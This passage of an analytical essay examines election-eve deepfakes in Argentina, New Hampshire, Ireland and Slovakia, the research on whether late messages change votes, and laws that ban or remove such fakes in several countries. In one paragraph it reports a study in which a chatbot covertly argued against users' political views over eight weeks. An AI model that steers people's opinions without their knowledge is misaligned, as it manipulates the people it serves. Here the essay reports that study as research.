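Even so, the correction came after some people had voted, or just before. Finding the original advertisement made verification faster, but someone still had to notice the clip, write the article and publish it on a weekend.

Other fakes had come a little earlier. In the days before the vote, a video showed Jorge Taiana, a leading opposition candidate in Buenos Aires Province, withdrawing from the race. Two days before the vote, a false advertisement had Milei promising to stop wasting money on pensions and disabled people. Chequeado's *Quinto panorama anti desinformación de cara a las elecciones legislativas* (2025) describes both, along with a video of the province's governor, Axel Kicillof, that began as comedy. The TikTok account that posted it had said it was AI-made, but other users copied it without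 the explanation and passed it off as a real confession of failure.

Chequeado concluded that the campaign's typical AI fakes falsely announced a change of candidate or endorsement. It also recorded a case in which social media users accused Milei's party of using AI to enlarge the crowd at a rally in Entre Ríos, though the pictures were genuine. Judicial inquiries into the Taiana and Macri videos followed, according to the OECD's *Argentine Justice Investigates AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Targeting Political Candidates During 2025 Elections* (2025). Such inquiries may identify those responsible, but they can't change votes already cast.

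### New Hampshire, January 2024

Phone calls using a cloned voice of President Biden reached people in New Hampshire on Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before the state's primary. The state attorney general later estimated that 5,000 to 25,000 calls had gone out. Biden's name was not on the ballot, and his supporters were asking people to write it in. The calls suggested that a vote on Tuesday would be wasted and that people should save it for November.

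People noticed the fake quickly, partly because its maker had faked the caller ID to show the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was working on the write-in effort. Some recipients called her. On Monday, the day before the vote and within about a day of the calls, the attorney general's office announced that the voice appeared to be artificial and told voters to disregard the message.

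Everyone who was going to hear the recording had heard it by the time the calls stopped, and no platform could label it or take it down afterwards. No survey has established how many of those people saw the news on Monday or heard about it from someone else. The calls reached a limited number of people because each one cost money and recipients couldn't pass it on with one tap, as they could with a post.

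### Ireland, October 2025

Ireland elected a president on Friday 24 October 2025. Early that week, a Facebook account called "RTÉ News AI" posted a fake bulletin from the public broadcaster. A copy of the newsreader Sharon Ní Bheoláin announced that Catherine Connolly, the leading candidate, had withdrawn. A copy of Connolly confirmed it, a fake supporter shouted "No, Catherine", and a copy of RTÉ's political correspondent said that Friday's election was cancelled and that Connolly's rival, Heather Humphreys, would be appointed the next day.

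The video stayed on Facebook for almost 12 hours and had almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares, according to The Irish Times. Some reports mistook the views for shares, which exaggerated the sharing about 150 times. The Irish Times reports that Meta removed the account on Wednesday after the Irish Independent contacted it. RTÉ's *AI-generated deepfake videos target presidential election*, written that Wednesday, says Meta removed the page on Tuesday. A removal around midnight would explain the difference.

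Art O'Leary, who heads the Electoral Commission, gave a more favourable account to a parliamentary committee the next month. His office had caught the video "within minutes of it appearing online" and the system had worked with Meta, he said, according to RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*. Both accounts can be true if he meant when his office noticed the video. In that case, assuming his staff reported it promptly, Meta took more than 11 hours to act on an official warning about a false announcement that the election was cancelled. He may also have meant a different copy. Coimisiún na Meán, the media regulator, had contacted the platforms too, but its chairman told the committee that its role was to judge their response, not to request removals.

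Copies of the Connolly video were still up on YouTube on Wednesday morning, on a channel that had been active for more than a month. YouTube had labelled the videos as synthetic, but Facebook had not. Ciarán O'Connor of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue told RTÉ that the people behind the channel had been producing AI videos about the election for weeks, so moderators had a chance to stop them before the Connolly video appeared.

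The lie was plausible because another candidate, Jim Gavin, really had stopped campaigning earlier in the month, although his name stayed on the ballot. Barry Scannell, a lawyer who advises the Irish government on AI, wrote that he had checked other news sites for reports of Connolly's withdrawal before he thought to look at the page the claim came from.

His check worked because Irish newsrooms were free to report, so the absence of the story elsewhere was good evidence that it was false. In a country where broadcasters must stop discussing candidates, a voter who hears nothing about a withdrawal on the radio learns much less. Ireland's old moratorium would not have affected this video, however, because it would have begun at 14:00 on Thursday, well after Meta had removed the account.

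### Did silence make correction slower?

The table gives the earliest correction whose time is known and which referred to the particular fake.

| Case | Silence rule | Correction lag | Time left before polls opened | Platform or court action | Recorded audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France 2017 | Began as the campaign replied | About 3 hours | 32 hours | Commission asked media not to publish | No comparable figure |
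| Slovakia 2023 | In force | Just under 10 hours | 33 hours | Meta acted late the same evening | More than 130,000 views |
| Buenos Aires, May 2025 | In force | About 4 hours | Under 10 hours | Court order by 02:49, compliance unclear | 500,000 to 14 million views |
| Argentina, October 2025 | In force | A day or less | Little or none | Judicial inquiries afterwards | No comparable figure |
| New Hampshire 2024 | None | About a day | About a day | Nothing to remove | 5,000 to 25,000 calls |
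| Ireland 2025 | None | About a day or less | About 2 days | Meta removed it after almost 12 hours | Almost 30,000 views |

On these figures, silence rules did not delay the first correction. The lags were shortest in France and Buenos Aires, where people answered just before or during a silence period. But the comparison is weak because the record gives only the day of the correction, not the hour, for the two cases without a silence rule. New Hampshire's lag was longer than Buenos Aires', but Ireland's may have been shorter. Six cases are also too few to separate the effect of the rule from other differences between them.

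Two of those differences probably mattered more than the rule. Macri had a large following on X and could deny the fake himself, whereas Tódová at first saw no need to respond. A false withdrawal is also quicker to disprove than a false private conversation, which may be why the Slovak lag is the longest that anyone measured in hours. These are also the cases that became famous, and few people outside a constituency would have heard of a fake that a campaign disproved in twenty minutes.

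Platform response times are also hard to compare because they are measured from different starting points. Meta took almost 12 hours to act on the Connolly video, counted from its upload, and 73 minutes to act on the clone of Shen Po-yang's voice in Taipei, counted only from the campaign's report.

Election silence may have had more effect on how many people saw a correction than on how soon the first one appeared. In Slovakia, the clearest example, broadcasters had a finished fact-check and a whole day on which they were reluctant or unable to use it. Wider coverage might not have helped, though. The rough calculation for the hospital clip suggested that a broadcast correction does more good than harm only once about 19 per cent of the audience has heard the fake, even if the station doesn't play it. Slovakia had about 4.4 million eligible voters, so 130,000 views represent at most 3 per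 cent of them. Uncounted listeners in emails and closed groups would have to bring the total to more than six times that figure before a national broadcast was clearly worthwhile.

In Buenos Aires, by contrast, even the lower estimate of 500,000 views equals a fifth of the city's electorate, and if the higher one is right, nearly all voters had at least heard about the video. A blanket ban on discussing it would have done real damage there. Argentina's rule, at least as people applied it that weekend, left them free to respond to it.

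## Do last-minute fakes change how people vote?

The view counts from those six cases show roughly how many people saw a fake, but they don't measure how many voted differently because of it. There are good reasons to worry that some did. In Dan's experiment, fake scandal videos made people less willing to vote for an innocent politician. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* tested deepfakes of politicians that a first-year undergraduate made quickly with easily available online tools, and in some cases they reduced people's stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20 per cent. Many voters also make up their minds in the last day or two, and a few hundred votes can decide a close race.

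But these experiments measured what people said in a survey straight after watching. Political scientists have spent two decades testing real campaign messages on voters and have found much smaller effects.

### What campaign experiments suggest about late messages

In January 2006 Rick Perry, the governor of Texas, was running for re-election and let researchers randomly choose when his advertisements would start in 18 of the state's media markets. For *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) interviewed about 1,000 registered voters a day. Perry's standing rose by an average of 4.73 percentage points in weeks when the television ads were on air. A week later the effect was −0.17 points, indistinguishable from zero. The researchers concluded that the ads had probably brought favourable thoughts about Perry to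 mind for a while without changing viewers' settled opinion of him.

Perry's ads ran in January and the primary was in March, so their effect had vanished before anyone voted. *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, puts the cost of the Texas effect at under $5 a vote, but adds that little of the effect may remain a week or two later. If a fake is released the evening before the vote, its effect has no time to fade.

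The opposing evidence comes from *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017), which combined 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising in the United States with nine new studies. Its best estimate was that campaign contact within two months of a general election persuaded 1 voter in 800, and the highest figure consistent with the evidence was 1 in 175. Contact many months earlier did change some minds, but the effect faded, and the same tactics usually stopped working as the election approached.

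Kalla and Broockman think that by the final weeks voters already know as much as they want to about the candidates, and most decide based on party. So a late message reaches people when they are hardest to persuade, though its effect can't fade before the vote.

A fake differs from most of the messages in those experiments because it tells voters something they have not heard before. One of the two late campaigns that clearly worked had used a survey to identify individual persuadable voters. Such efforts seem to succeed when an opponent holds an unusually unpopular position that these voters don't know about. That is rare in real campaigns, but someone who makes a deepfake can invent the position.

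In elections where voters couldn't choose by party, campaigns persuaded people even at a late stage. The average effect was 3.2 points in ballot measures and 4.5 points in primaries, although the uncertainty range for primaries includes zero. A late fake should therefore be more dangerous in a referendum, a primary or a non-partisan race for mayor than in a contest between two established parties. Voters may also have been easier to sway in the Buenos Aires case than the general-election figures imply, because they only had to switch between two neighbouring right-wing parties.

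### Are deepfakes more persuasive than text or ordinary video?

Most experiments find that a deepfake persuades about as well as the same lie in another form. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger showed Americans an imitation Facebook feed that mixed real news with an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, who had run for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination. Some people saw the scandal as a deepfake video, and others got it as audio, text or a performance by an impersonator. The video and the text each deceived 42 per cent of people and the audio 44 per cent, according to a summary, *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?* The deepfake lowered opinions of Warren only slightly more than the other versions did. However, the study ran in autumn 2020, and video tools have improved enormously since.

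Newer studies have had mixed results. In Dan's experiment, fake videos damaged the politician and text-only fakes did not. In *An Average Joe*, with 443 participants, deepfakes were not consistently more effective than plain text. According to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, the video version also included a headline, an image and text, so adding a video to a written story made no reliable difference. The fakes targeted two well-known Irish politicians, Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald, so participants may have had more to weigh the story against.

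Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, compared text with AI-generated pictures and with genuine videos taken out of context. The videos were more credible than text when the subject was Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but not when it was the disappearance of flight MH370, so the effect of the format probably depends on the story.

In a Utah Valley University study, *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026) asked 632 Americans how they would vote on a fictional housing measure, showed them a real or AI-generated video for or against it, and asked again. They found no significant difference in how far the two kinds of video moved opinion. Only 16.4 per cent of those who saw a deepfake identified it, even after learning that they might have seen one.

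The detection result is striking, but the opinion result is weaker evidence. The team recorded how much each person's opinion changed but not in which direction, so someone the video pushed away from its position counted as influenced. The study had no group that watched no video, and people often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice. The real and synthetic speakers also made the same arguments. The study therefore suggests that viewers respond similarly to synthetic and human advocates, but it does not test the effect of a deepfake that shows a politician making a false confession.

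Deepfakes of politicians seem to change opinions of the politician more than opinions about the issue. According to Petrova, the fake Pelosi speech did not make Americans more sympathetic to the Capitol rioters, but it lowered their opinion of Pelosi, and a second viewing lowered it further. Since most elections are choices between people, lowering opinions of a politician is more useful to whoever made the fake than changing opinions about an issue.

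All these studies showed the fake to people who had agreed to pay attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, show how much that can matter, though they tested a chatbot rather than a video. They recruited 3,160 people to use it in their daily lives. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against their view on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation inside a survey shifted another group's attitudes by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no vote for a monthly payment, the stealth chatbot's effect was 1 percentage point and the open conversation's was 21.

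Simply dividing the deepfake results by ten would be wrong, because the chatbot's effect was small partly for lack of chances to persuade. In the persuasion group, 40 per cent of people never had a conversation in which the subject came up, and when it did, the chatbot was meant to mention it only in passing. A count of a clip's views, by contrast, already leaves out people who never came across it. Still, someone who half-watches a clip in a feed is not like a paid participant, and will often hear from a friend that it is fake. The surveys measure opinions soon after exposure, which is usually unrealistic but suits an election-eve fake, since the voter may be in a polling station within hours.

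### How many votes could a clip move?

A rough estimate needs only a few figures:

votes moved = views × share who are eligible × share who vote × share undecided × share persuaded

An undecided voter might have chosen either candidate. For each one the clip persuades, its target therefore loses half a vote on average and the rival gains half a vote, which changes the gap between them by one vote.

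The table applies this to the Irish video that announced Catherine Connolly's withdrawal and to an invented close race in which the hospital clip circulates. The Irish view count, turnout and result are real, and the turnout and result come from International IDEA's *Presidential Election, 24 October 2025*. The other percentages are guesses, though the 5 per cent persuaded is about what Perry's ads achieved in the weeks they were on air.

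| | Irish withdrawal video | Hospital clip |
|---|---|---|
| Views or listeners | 30,000 | 200,000 |
| Eligible to vote in the race | 24,000 (80%) | 100,000 (50%) |
| Actually vote | 11,000 (45.8%) | 50,000 (50%) |
| Undecided | 2,200 (20%) | 10,000 (20%) |
| Persuaded | 110 (5%) | 500 (5%) |
| Winning margin | About 490,000 | 400 |

In Ireland the guesses hardly matter, because Connolly won 63 per cent of first-preference votes against 29 per cent for Heather Humphreys. Even if every view had come from a different Connolly supporter who then switched to Humphreys, the lead would have fallen by 60,000 votes, or about an eighth. For any fake, each viewer can change the margin by at most two votes, so a fake with fewer viewers than half the margin did not decide the result. This check works only if the view count includes copies, and some copies of the Irish video were on YouTube.

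The hospital clip would narrowly change the result in the invented race. If it persuaded 3 per cent of undecided voters instead of 5, the candidate would still win by 100 votes. The other three percentages are no more certain. If each of the four could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, the clip might have moved anywhere from about 100 to 2,500 votes.

Kalla and Broockman's rates apply to everyone a campaign contacts, not only the undecided, so they give another way to estimate the effect. If 1 in 800 of the 50,000 voters who heard the clip switched sides, the lead would shrink by 125 votes and the candidate would still win. If 1 in 175 switched, it would shrink by 571 and the candidate would lose. In a race this close, the sceptical evidence can't rule out that a fake decided the result, and nobody could prove afterwards that it did.

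### Did the recording decide the Slovak election?

A week after the Slovak vote of September 2023, The Times' *Was Slovakia election the first swung by deepfakes?* (2023) reported that Robert Fico's party, Smer, had trailed Michal Šimečka's Progressive Slovakia by several points in the exit polls but then beat it by 23 per cent to 18. The fake recording of Šimečka had appeared two days before the vote, so many people linked it to the result.

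The exit polls are weak evidence that the recording changed votes. An exit poll asks people how they have just voted, so anyone the recording had swayed would already have voted differently and could have told the pollster. A gap between an exit poll and the count therefore points to a problem with the poll.

De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, attribute the gap between the polls and the result to distrustful Fico supporters' reluctance to talk to pollsters. Tomáš Valášek, a vice-president of Progressive Slovakia, told The Times much the same, saying that many of them thought the pollsters were part of a plot to rig the election. Smer's win was also less of an upset than it looked. On 27 September, the day before the recording appeared, Goldsmith (2023) described Smer as the leader in the polls. The National Democratic Institute, an American organisation that supports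 democracy abroad, called the victory "not entirely unexpected" in *Slovakia's September 2023 Election* (2023).

De Nadal and Jančárik's longer explanation begins more than a decade before the recording. Websites and social media accounts had been spreading pro-Kremlin stories in Slovakia since at least 2010, and had cast doubt on the 2019 and 2020 elections. An unstable government had collapsed in December 2022, and only 18 per cent of Slovaks trusted the government before the vote. More than half the population believed claims of election manipulation. Support for Ukraine had weakened as energy costs and refugee numbers rose, and 69 per cent thought refugees received preferential treatment. Many Slovaks also felt an old cultural tie to Russia. Fico's promise to end military aid to Ukraine appealed to voters who already held these views.

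These conditions can explain Fico's victory without the recording, but they don't show that it had no effect. They also made the recording easier to believe, because people who already thought elections were rigged heard what seemed to be a politician planning to rig one. De Nadal and Jančárik accept this, and they also warn against assuming that few people saw the fake, because nobody has measured how far it travelled on Telegram and in private messages.

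The recording is unlikely to have changed the order of the parties. Smer finished about 148,000 votes ahead, so some 74,000 people would have had to switch from Progressive Slovakia to Smer for the recording to account for its lead. That is 57 per cent of the 130,000 recorded views. Tomáš Kriššák of Gerulata Technologies, a Slovak company that tracks disinformation, told The Times that hundreds of thousands heard it. Even with 500,000 listeners, 15 per cent would have had to switch, about 26 times Kalla and Broockman's most optimistic rate. Kriššák also found that the clip spread particularly on Telegram channels full of support for Smer, where few followers were left to win over.

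The recording could have brought extra people to the polls instead. Veronika Hincová Frankovská of the fact-checking organisation Demagog SK suspected that it had mobilised Progressive Slovakia's opponents. Afifi argues in *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* that it galvanised disenchanted voters, but acknowledges that the analysis is speculative because data are lacking. Mobilisation would have had to affect even more people to explain Smer's lead, because each extra Smer voter adds one vote to the gap, whereas each voter who switches from Progressive Slovakia to Smer adds two. Valášek said his party's own analysis found that it had been better at winning over undecided voters in the last days. He had a motive to blame the fake for the defeat, so his denial deserves some weight.

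A smaller effect could have changed who governed without changing who came first. Fico formed a coalition with Hlas and the nationalist SNS, which together with Smer had 79 of the 150 seats. SNS cleared the 5 per cent threshold to enter parliament by only about 19,000 votes. Had it missed, the other parties would have shared its 10 seats, leaving Smer and Hlas with about 73, three short of a majority. To supply those 19,000 votes, the recording would have had to win over about 4 per cent of 500,000 listeners. This possibility is the hardest to rule out from the vote counts, but 4 per cent is still a lot, and there is no evidence that the clip moved people to SNS.

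A panel survey would have given better evidence. It could have asked people before 28 September how they planned to vote, then asked the same people after the election how they had voted and whether they had heard the recording. Researchers could then have compared people with the same original intentions who did and did not hear it. Two separate polls of 1,000 people would not have been enough, because they can't reliably detect a change smaller than about 3.5 points for a party on about 20 per cent.

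### What reviews of recent elections have found

Early counts of election deepfakes were reassuring. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University reviewed 78 from the 2024 elections and found that about half were not meant to deceive anyone. Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the many faces of political deepfakes* reached a similar conclusion from a Purdue University database in which many entries were satire or flattered a candidate. Both counts reflect the tools and habits of 2024. Chequeado observed that fake audio had previously been the harder problem in Argentina because fake videos had obvious flaws, but that AI-made video was widespread by late 2025.

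Elections since then have brought more fakes but little evidence that they changed results. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) found that most synthetic images came from accounts with few followers and reached small audiences. Realistic fabrications were rare but drew more engagement than most other political fakes. Low average reach therefore does not rule out harm from a single convincing fake.

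Bangladesh had far more hostile material before its election of 12 February 2026. Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh's 2026 election* (2026) cites a study that identified 72 cases of AI-manipulated content. Forty-seven of them targeted the Bangladesh Nationalist Party, which won in a landslide. The result doesn't show that the fakes failed, because the party may have attracted the most attacks by already being ahead, and nobody knows how large the landslide would have been without them. The article also gives no evidence for its claim that a fake photograph from December, of a student leader having tea with the alleged gunman in a political shooting, greatly influenced the election.

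Some of the material seems to have had no persuasive purpose. Graphika, a company that tracks influence operations, followed 176 fake accounts on X before Colombia's parliamentary elections of March 2026. The accounts posted links about once a minute, day and night, and promoted material both for and against President Gustavo Petro.

In the United States, political opponents have openly made deepfakes of candidates. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes an advertisement from the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm in which the Democrat James Talarico apparently speaks to the camera in a video he never filmed. Such an advertisement is easier to trace than an anonymous clip, and the target can hold someone responsible. Catalogues of deepfakes depend on what fact-checkers and reporters find, so they are least complete for voice clips in private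 groups, where an election-eve fake could have most of its effect unnoticed.

### Harm that the winning margin doesn't show

Kalla and Broockman point out that campaigns can raise turnout even though they rarely change votes, which suggests that whether people vote is easier to influence than whom they choose. A procedural lie, such as a false election date, acts on turnout, and it works on committed supporters as well as undecided voters.

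The Irish video claimed that the election was cancelled, so the number at risk was closer to the 11,000 viewers who would have voted than to the 2,200 who were undecided. If 5 per cent of the 11,000 had believed it and stayed at home, 550 people would have lost their vote, though Connolly would still have won easily.

Other lies target the election itself. Graphika reported that fabricated videos accused Bangladesh's election commission of stuffing ballot boxes before the vote, and that AI-generated articles accused the commission that ran the Tibetan exiles' election of ignoring complaints. Such claims can outlast the campaign because the losing side can repeat them whenever it wants to dispute the result.

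Ireland had a campaign of this sort alongside the Connolly video. Social media posts urged people to spoil their ballots, and some claimed the vote was rigged. The campaign peaked in the final days. According to International IDEA, voters spoiled 213,738 ballots, an unprecedented 12.9 per cent of those cast. Spoiling a ballot is a legitimate protest, and many people probably did it because they disliked the choice of candidates. Nobody can say how many acted on a false claim, or how much the campaign's AI-generated posts contributed. But a study of only the gap between Connolly and Humphreys would leave out these ballots.

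A fake can also leave people in lasting disagreement about what happened. Monika Tódová, the journalist in the Slovak recording, said that her friends and readers recognised it as a fake, while people who voted for Smer or the far-right party Republic thought it was real. She considered the fake harmful whether or not it changed any votes.

The effects of casting false doubt on genuine footage are harder to measure. In an experiment with 788 people, Marquart found that calling an authentic video misinformation or disinformation lowered its credibility for at least three days, even when the accusation came after a delay, but did not change people's views on the policy in question. Experiments reviewed by Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) gave inconclusive results when politicians falsely blamed disinformation for a scandal and the evidence against them was a video.

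## Can election law stop or remove a late fake in time?

Legislators in several countries have acted without waiting for proof that late fakes change results. Some have set a synthetic-media window, a fixed period before a vote when publishing certain synthetic media about candidates is illegal. Others have set a removal deadline, the time a platform has to take an item down after an order or notice. Brazil uses both, and both applied to its 2026 vote on 4 October and presidential runoff on 25 October.

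### Brazil's 72-hour window

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) writes the detailed rules for campaigns and judges disputes about them. On 2 March 2026 the TSE's judges unanimously approved *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), which forbids anyone to publish, republish or pay to promote new AI-made or AI-altered content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure. The ban runs from 72 hours before the vote to 24 hours after it and applies even to content that carries the AI label Brazil requires. Platforms must remove violations immediately, on their own initiative or when a court orders it.

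It is unclear when the 72 hours begin. Richter (2026), in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*, describes them only as the 72 hours before the election. Yuge (2026), in *Tribunal Superior Eleitoral aperta regras contra deepfakes e desinformação*, counts back from the opening of the polls, while O Popular (2026) counts back from the end of voting. Brazilian polls open at 08:00 and close at 17:00, Brasília time, so the ban began at one of those times on the Thursday before the vote. The Portuguese text fits O Popular's reading better, but a cautious campaign would have stopped by 08:00.

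Kassio Nunes Marques, the judge who drafted the resolution, told his colleagues that the window would rule out "unwanted surprises" in the most critical period of the election. He denied that the changes were meant to threaten and punish campaigners. The resolution explicitly allows campaigns to hand out leaflets in streets and squares, and he argued that courts should protect campaigning in the physical world because algorithms can't manipulate it. Another judge, Floriano de Azevedo Marques, also defended preventive measures against deepfakes, according to *TSE aposta em cooperação com plataformas e restrições a conteúdo sintético* (Coutinho, 2026).

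Using the threat of punishment to keep fakes offline is attractive because a late correction stops little of a post's spread.

### What the window added

Three organisations that work on free expression and internet policy, Article 19, Aláfia Lab and IRIS, examined the resolution soon after it appeared. In their analysis, *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026) welcomed several parts of the resolution, including a rule that stops AI chatbots from recommending candidates. They presumed that the judges created the window with the Buenos Aires video of Mauricio Macri in mind, but doubted that the window was well drafted.

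Critics mainly objected that a ban on AI content about candidates in the last 72 hours before the vote could forbid what was already illegal. Brazil had banned campaign deepfakes at all times since 2024. That ban covers synthetic audio and video that create or alter the image or voice of anyone, living, dead or fictional, even with the person's consent. The courts had also not settled what counted as a deepfake. Some judges read the rule literally, so that any AI alteration of a person's image or voice was enough, while others thought the content also had to look authentic.

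The TSE settled part of this on 1 September, about a month before the first round, in a case concerning Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, who was running against President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. At his party's convention in July, an AI version of his imprisoned father, the former president Jair Bolsonaro, had urged people to support the senator. AP (2026) reports that the judges voted 4–3 not to punish him, because the video was for a private event before his candidacy was official. They also voted 5–2 to define a deepfake as synthetic content that is realistic to some degree and creates, reproduces or alters a person's image, voice or speech. According to Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026), the content has to be realistic enough to pass for a genuine recording, and the ban applies only to electoral propaganda. More than 50 other cases depended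 on the decision, including some over simulated endorsements and invented opinion polls, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026).

Under this definition, the window mostly adds a ban on material that is less likely to fool anyone. A labelled AI cartoon of Lula dancing was probably legal in September but illegal on the last Friday before the vote. The same was probably true of a labelled AI photograph of him, since the 2024 ban mentions only audio and video. But a cloned voice confessing to a crime in an anonymous campaign clip was already illegal all year.

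The window could still help moderators, who normally have to decide whether a clip is realistic, false or properly labelled. During the window, they only need to know whether AI made it and whether it shows a candidate or public figure. That takes seconds for a picture with a visible AI watermark. The window would save little time on the hospital clip, because someone would still have to find the audio specialist.

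### Who has to prove that a recording is real?

If proving digital manipulation would be too burdensome for the complainant, the resolution lets a judge, giving reasons, require whoever published the content to show that it is lawful. The publisher must then explain how and at which stages they used AI, and show that the information is true.

Boselli and colleagues warned that campaigns could use this against genuine material. Someone who filmed a candidate on a phone may have no record proving that AI wasn't used. People who repost a video usually can't access the original file, and automatic detectors still make too many mistakes to settle the question on their own. Suppose the candidate in the hospital clip really had promised the site to a developer. The candidate could call the recording fake on the evening before the vote and ask the judge to make the newspaper prove otherwise. The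 source might be unwilling to come forward, and the polls would open before anyone had examined the phone.

The judge does not have to agree, and having to give reasons is some protection. But the rule is most tempting when there is no time for expert evidence, which is also when wrongly siding with a guilty candidate does the most damage.

### Longer windows in Texas and South Korea

| | Brazil | Texas | South Korea |
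|---|---|---|---|
| Window | 72 hours before the vote to 24 hours after | 30 days before the vote | 90 days before the vote |
| What it bans | New AI content using a candidate's or public figure's image, voice or statements | Deepfake video made to deceive, and intended to injure a candidate or influence the result | AI-made sound, images or video for campaigning that are hard to tell from reality |
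| Is labelled content allowed? | No | The law has no labelling exception, but the video must be intended to deceive | No, though it is allowed with a label before the window begins |
| Maximum criminal penalty under the rule | None specific to the window | One year in jail and a $4,000 fine | Seven years in prison, or a fine of 50 million won |

Texas passed its law in 2019, when the concern was faked video. The law does not cover audio alone, so it would not have applied to the hospital clip or the cloned Biden call in New Hampshire.

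South Korea's ban, in force since January 2024, covers candidates' use of AI to promote themselves as well as to attack their opponents. In the 2022 presidential race, Yoon Suk Yeol's campaign answered voters' questions with an AI copy of the candidate. The new law forbids this in the last 90 days before a vote. The National Election Commission recorded 388 violations before the general election of April 2024 and more than 10,000 before the presidential election of June 2025. Better tools and easier detection could each explain some of the rise, but a ban with a possible prison sentence evidently did not stop people from making the material.

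How long a ban should last depends partly on when people vote. Brazil has no early voting, so a three-day ban covers the final days for everyone. In Texas, early voting begins about two and a half weeks before election day, so many people would vote before a three-day ban started. But a longer ban restricts more speech, including jokes, and covers days when there is still time to answer a false claim.

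### Whom do the bans deter?

A ban is most likely to deter people who can be identified and found, and who have something to lose. A Brazilian candidate who uses a deepfake can lose their registration or, after the election, their seat. Party staff, advertising agencies and broadcasters also have reasons to avoid prosecution. If a campaign wants to use a cloned voice in its last advertisement, its lawyer can cite the ban and say no.

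The person who posted the hospital clip from an anonymous account has much less to fear. In Slovakia, nobody managed to trace the recording of Michal Šimečka beyond a hidden private account. Police in the country that is voting usually can't reach foreign operators, such as those suspected of being behind the videos about American Senate candidates. In Buenos Aires, the fake Macri video already violated the rules of the silence period, and people shared it anyway.

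Identifying the person behind a fake doesn't guarantee a conviction. Investigators traced the New Hampshire calls to Steve Kramer, a political consultant, and the Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of all criminal charges in June 2025, almost a year and a half after the primary.

Brazil's resolution also exempts messages that individuals send by consent, whether privately or in restricted groups, from its rules on electoral propaganda. This protects ordinary conversation, but it also means that a voice clip could pass from one family group to another all weekend without anyone in those groups breaking the propaganda rules.

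A forger may not need AI. Two days before the first round of São Paulo's mayoral election in October 2024, the candidate Pablo Marçal posted a medical report that linked his rival Guilherme Boulos to cocaine. Police experts later found that its signature was forged. A pre-election rule on synthetic media would not have covered the report unless AI had produced it, but judges removed the posts under other rules the day after Marçal posted them.

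### What starts the clock?

Brazil set its fastest removal deadline ten days before the 2022 presidential runoff. On 20 October, the TSE gave platforms two hours to remove copies of content it had already found false, and one hour on the eve of the vote, Peduzzi reported for the state news agency Agência Brasil. The court could fine a platform 100,000 to 150,000 reais for every hour of delay.

Alexandre de Moraes, the court's president at the time, said reports of disinformation sent to platforms had risen by 1,671 per cent since the 2020 local elections. He compared the resolution to someone winning a court order against a lie and then asking the judge to extend it to identical copies. The prosecutor general challenged the resolution as censorship, but the Supreme Court left it in force.

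The two-hour deadline ran from the moment the platform received notice, and it applied only to content the court had already judged. Removing copies faster is useful, since the Macri video appeared on at least nine accounts. But a new fake on the eve of a vote would have to go through a complaint and a ruling before any short deadline applied.

The 2026 resolution kept the principle for copies that are identical or substantially equivalent, and made platforms liable if they know of a decision and fail to remove such copies immediately. It does not clearly define which event "immediately" is counted from. Boselli and colleagues list four possibilities: publication, the platform's discovery that the content is illegal, a user complaint, or a court order. Depending on which applies, a platform that removed a fake ten minutes after a court order might be on time or a day late.

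India combines a silence period with removal deadlines. In the 48 hours before voting ends, the Representation of the People Act 1951 forbids public meetings and the display of election material on television and similar devices. In May 2024, after a doctored video of the home minister, Amit Shah, spread, the Election Commission told parties to remove deepfakes from their own accounts within three hours of learning about them. In February 2026, the government cut the general deadline for platforms to obey a removal order from 36 hours to three.

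Authorities acted on more than 11,000 posts or links during India's 2026 state elections, which shows that officials can process complaints in large numbers. Judging the three-hour deadline would require knowing how long each item had been online before the order and how many people had already seen it. Government bodies in India can also order removals without a court ruling, which saves hours but gives officials power over their critics' posts. A platform that has three hours to decide and faces a penalty for delay has good reason to delete a post before checking it fully.

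Under a French law of December 2018, a judge can order measures against false claims in the three months before a national election, and must rule within 48 hours of receiving a complaint. The claim has to be deliberate, spread on a massive scale by artificial or automated means, and likely to distort the vote. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, added that both the falsity and the risk to the vote must be obvious.

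In May 2019 two left-wing politicians became the first people to use the procedure, asking a Paris judge to order the removal of a tweet in which the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, said protesters had attacked a hospital. The judge refused, finding that the tweet exaggerated a real event and that nobody had spread it by artificial means. Timing is also a problem for a late fake, because a complaint filed on Saturday evening might not get a ruling until Monday. The law doesn't apply to elections for mayor, so it would not cover the hospital clip.

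| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 2022 | The platform receives notice of a copy of something the court has already found false | 2 hours, or 1 hour on the eve of the vote |
| Brazil, 2026 | Unclear | "Immediate" removal |
| India, parties, 2024 | The party learns of a deepfake on its account | 3 hours |
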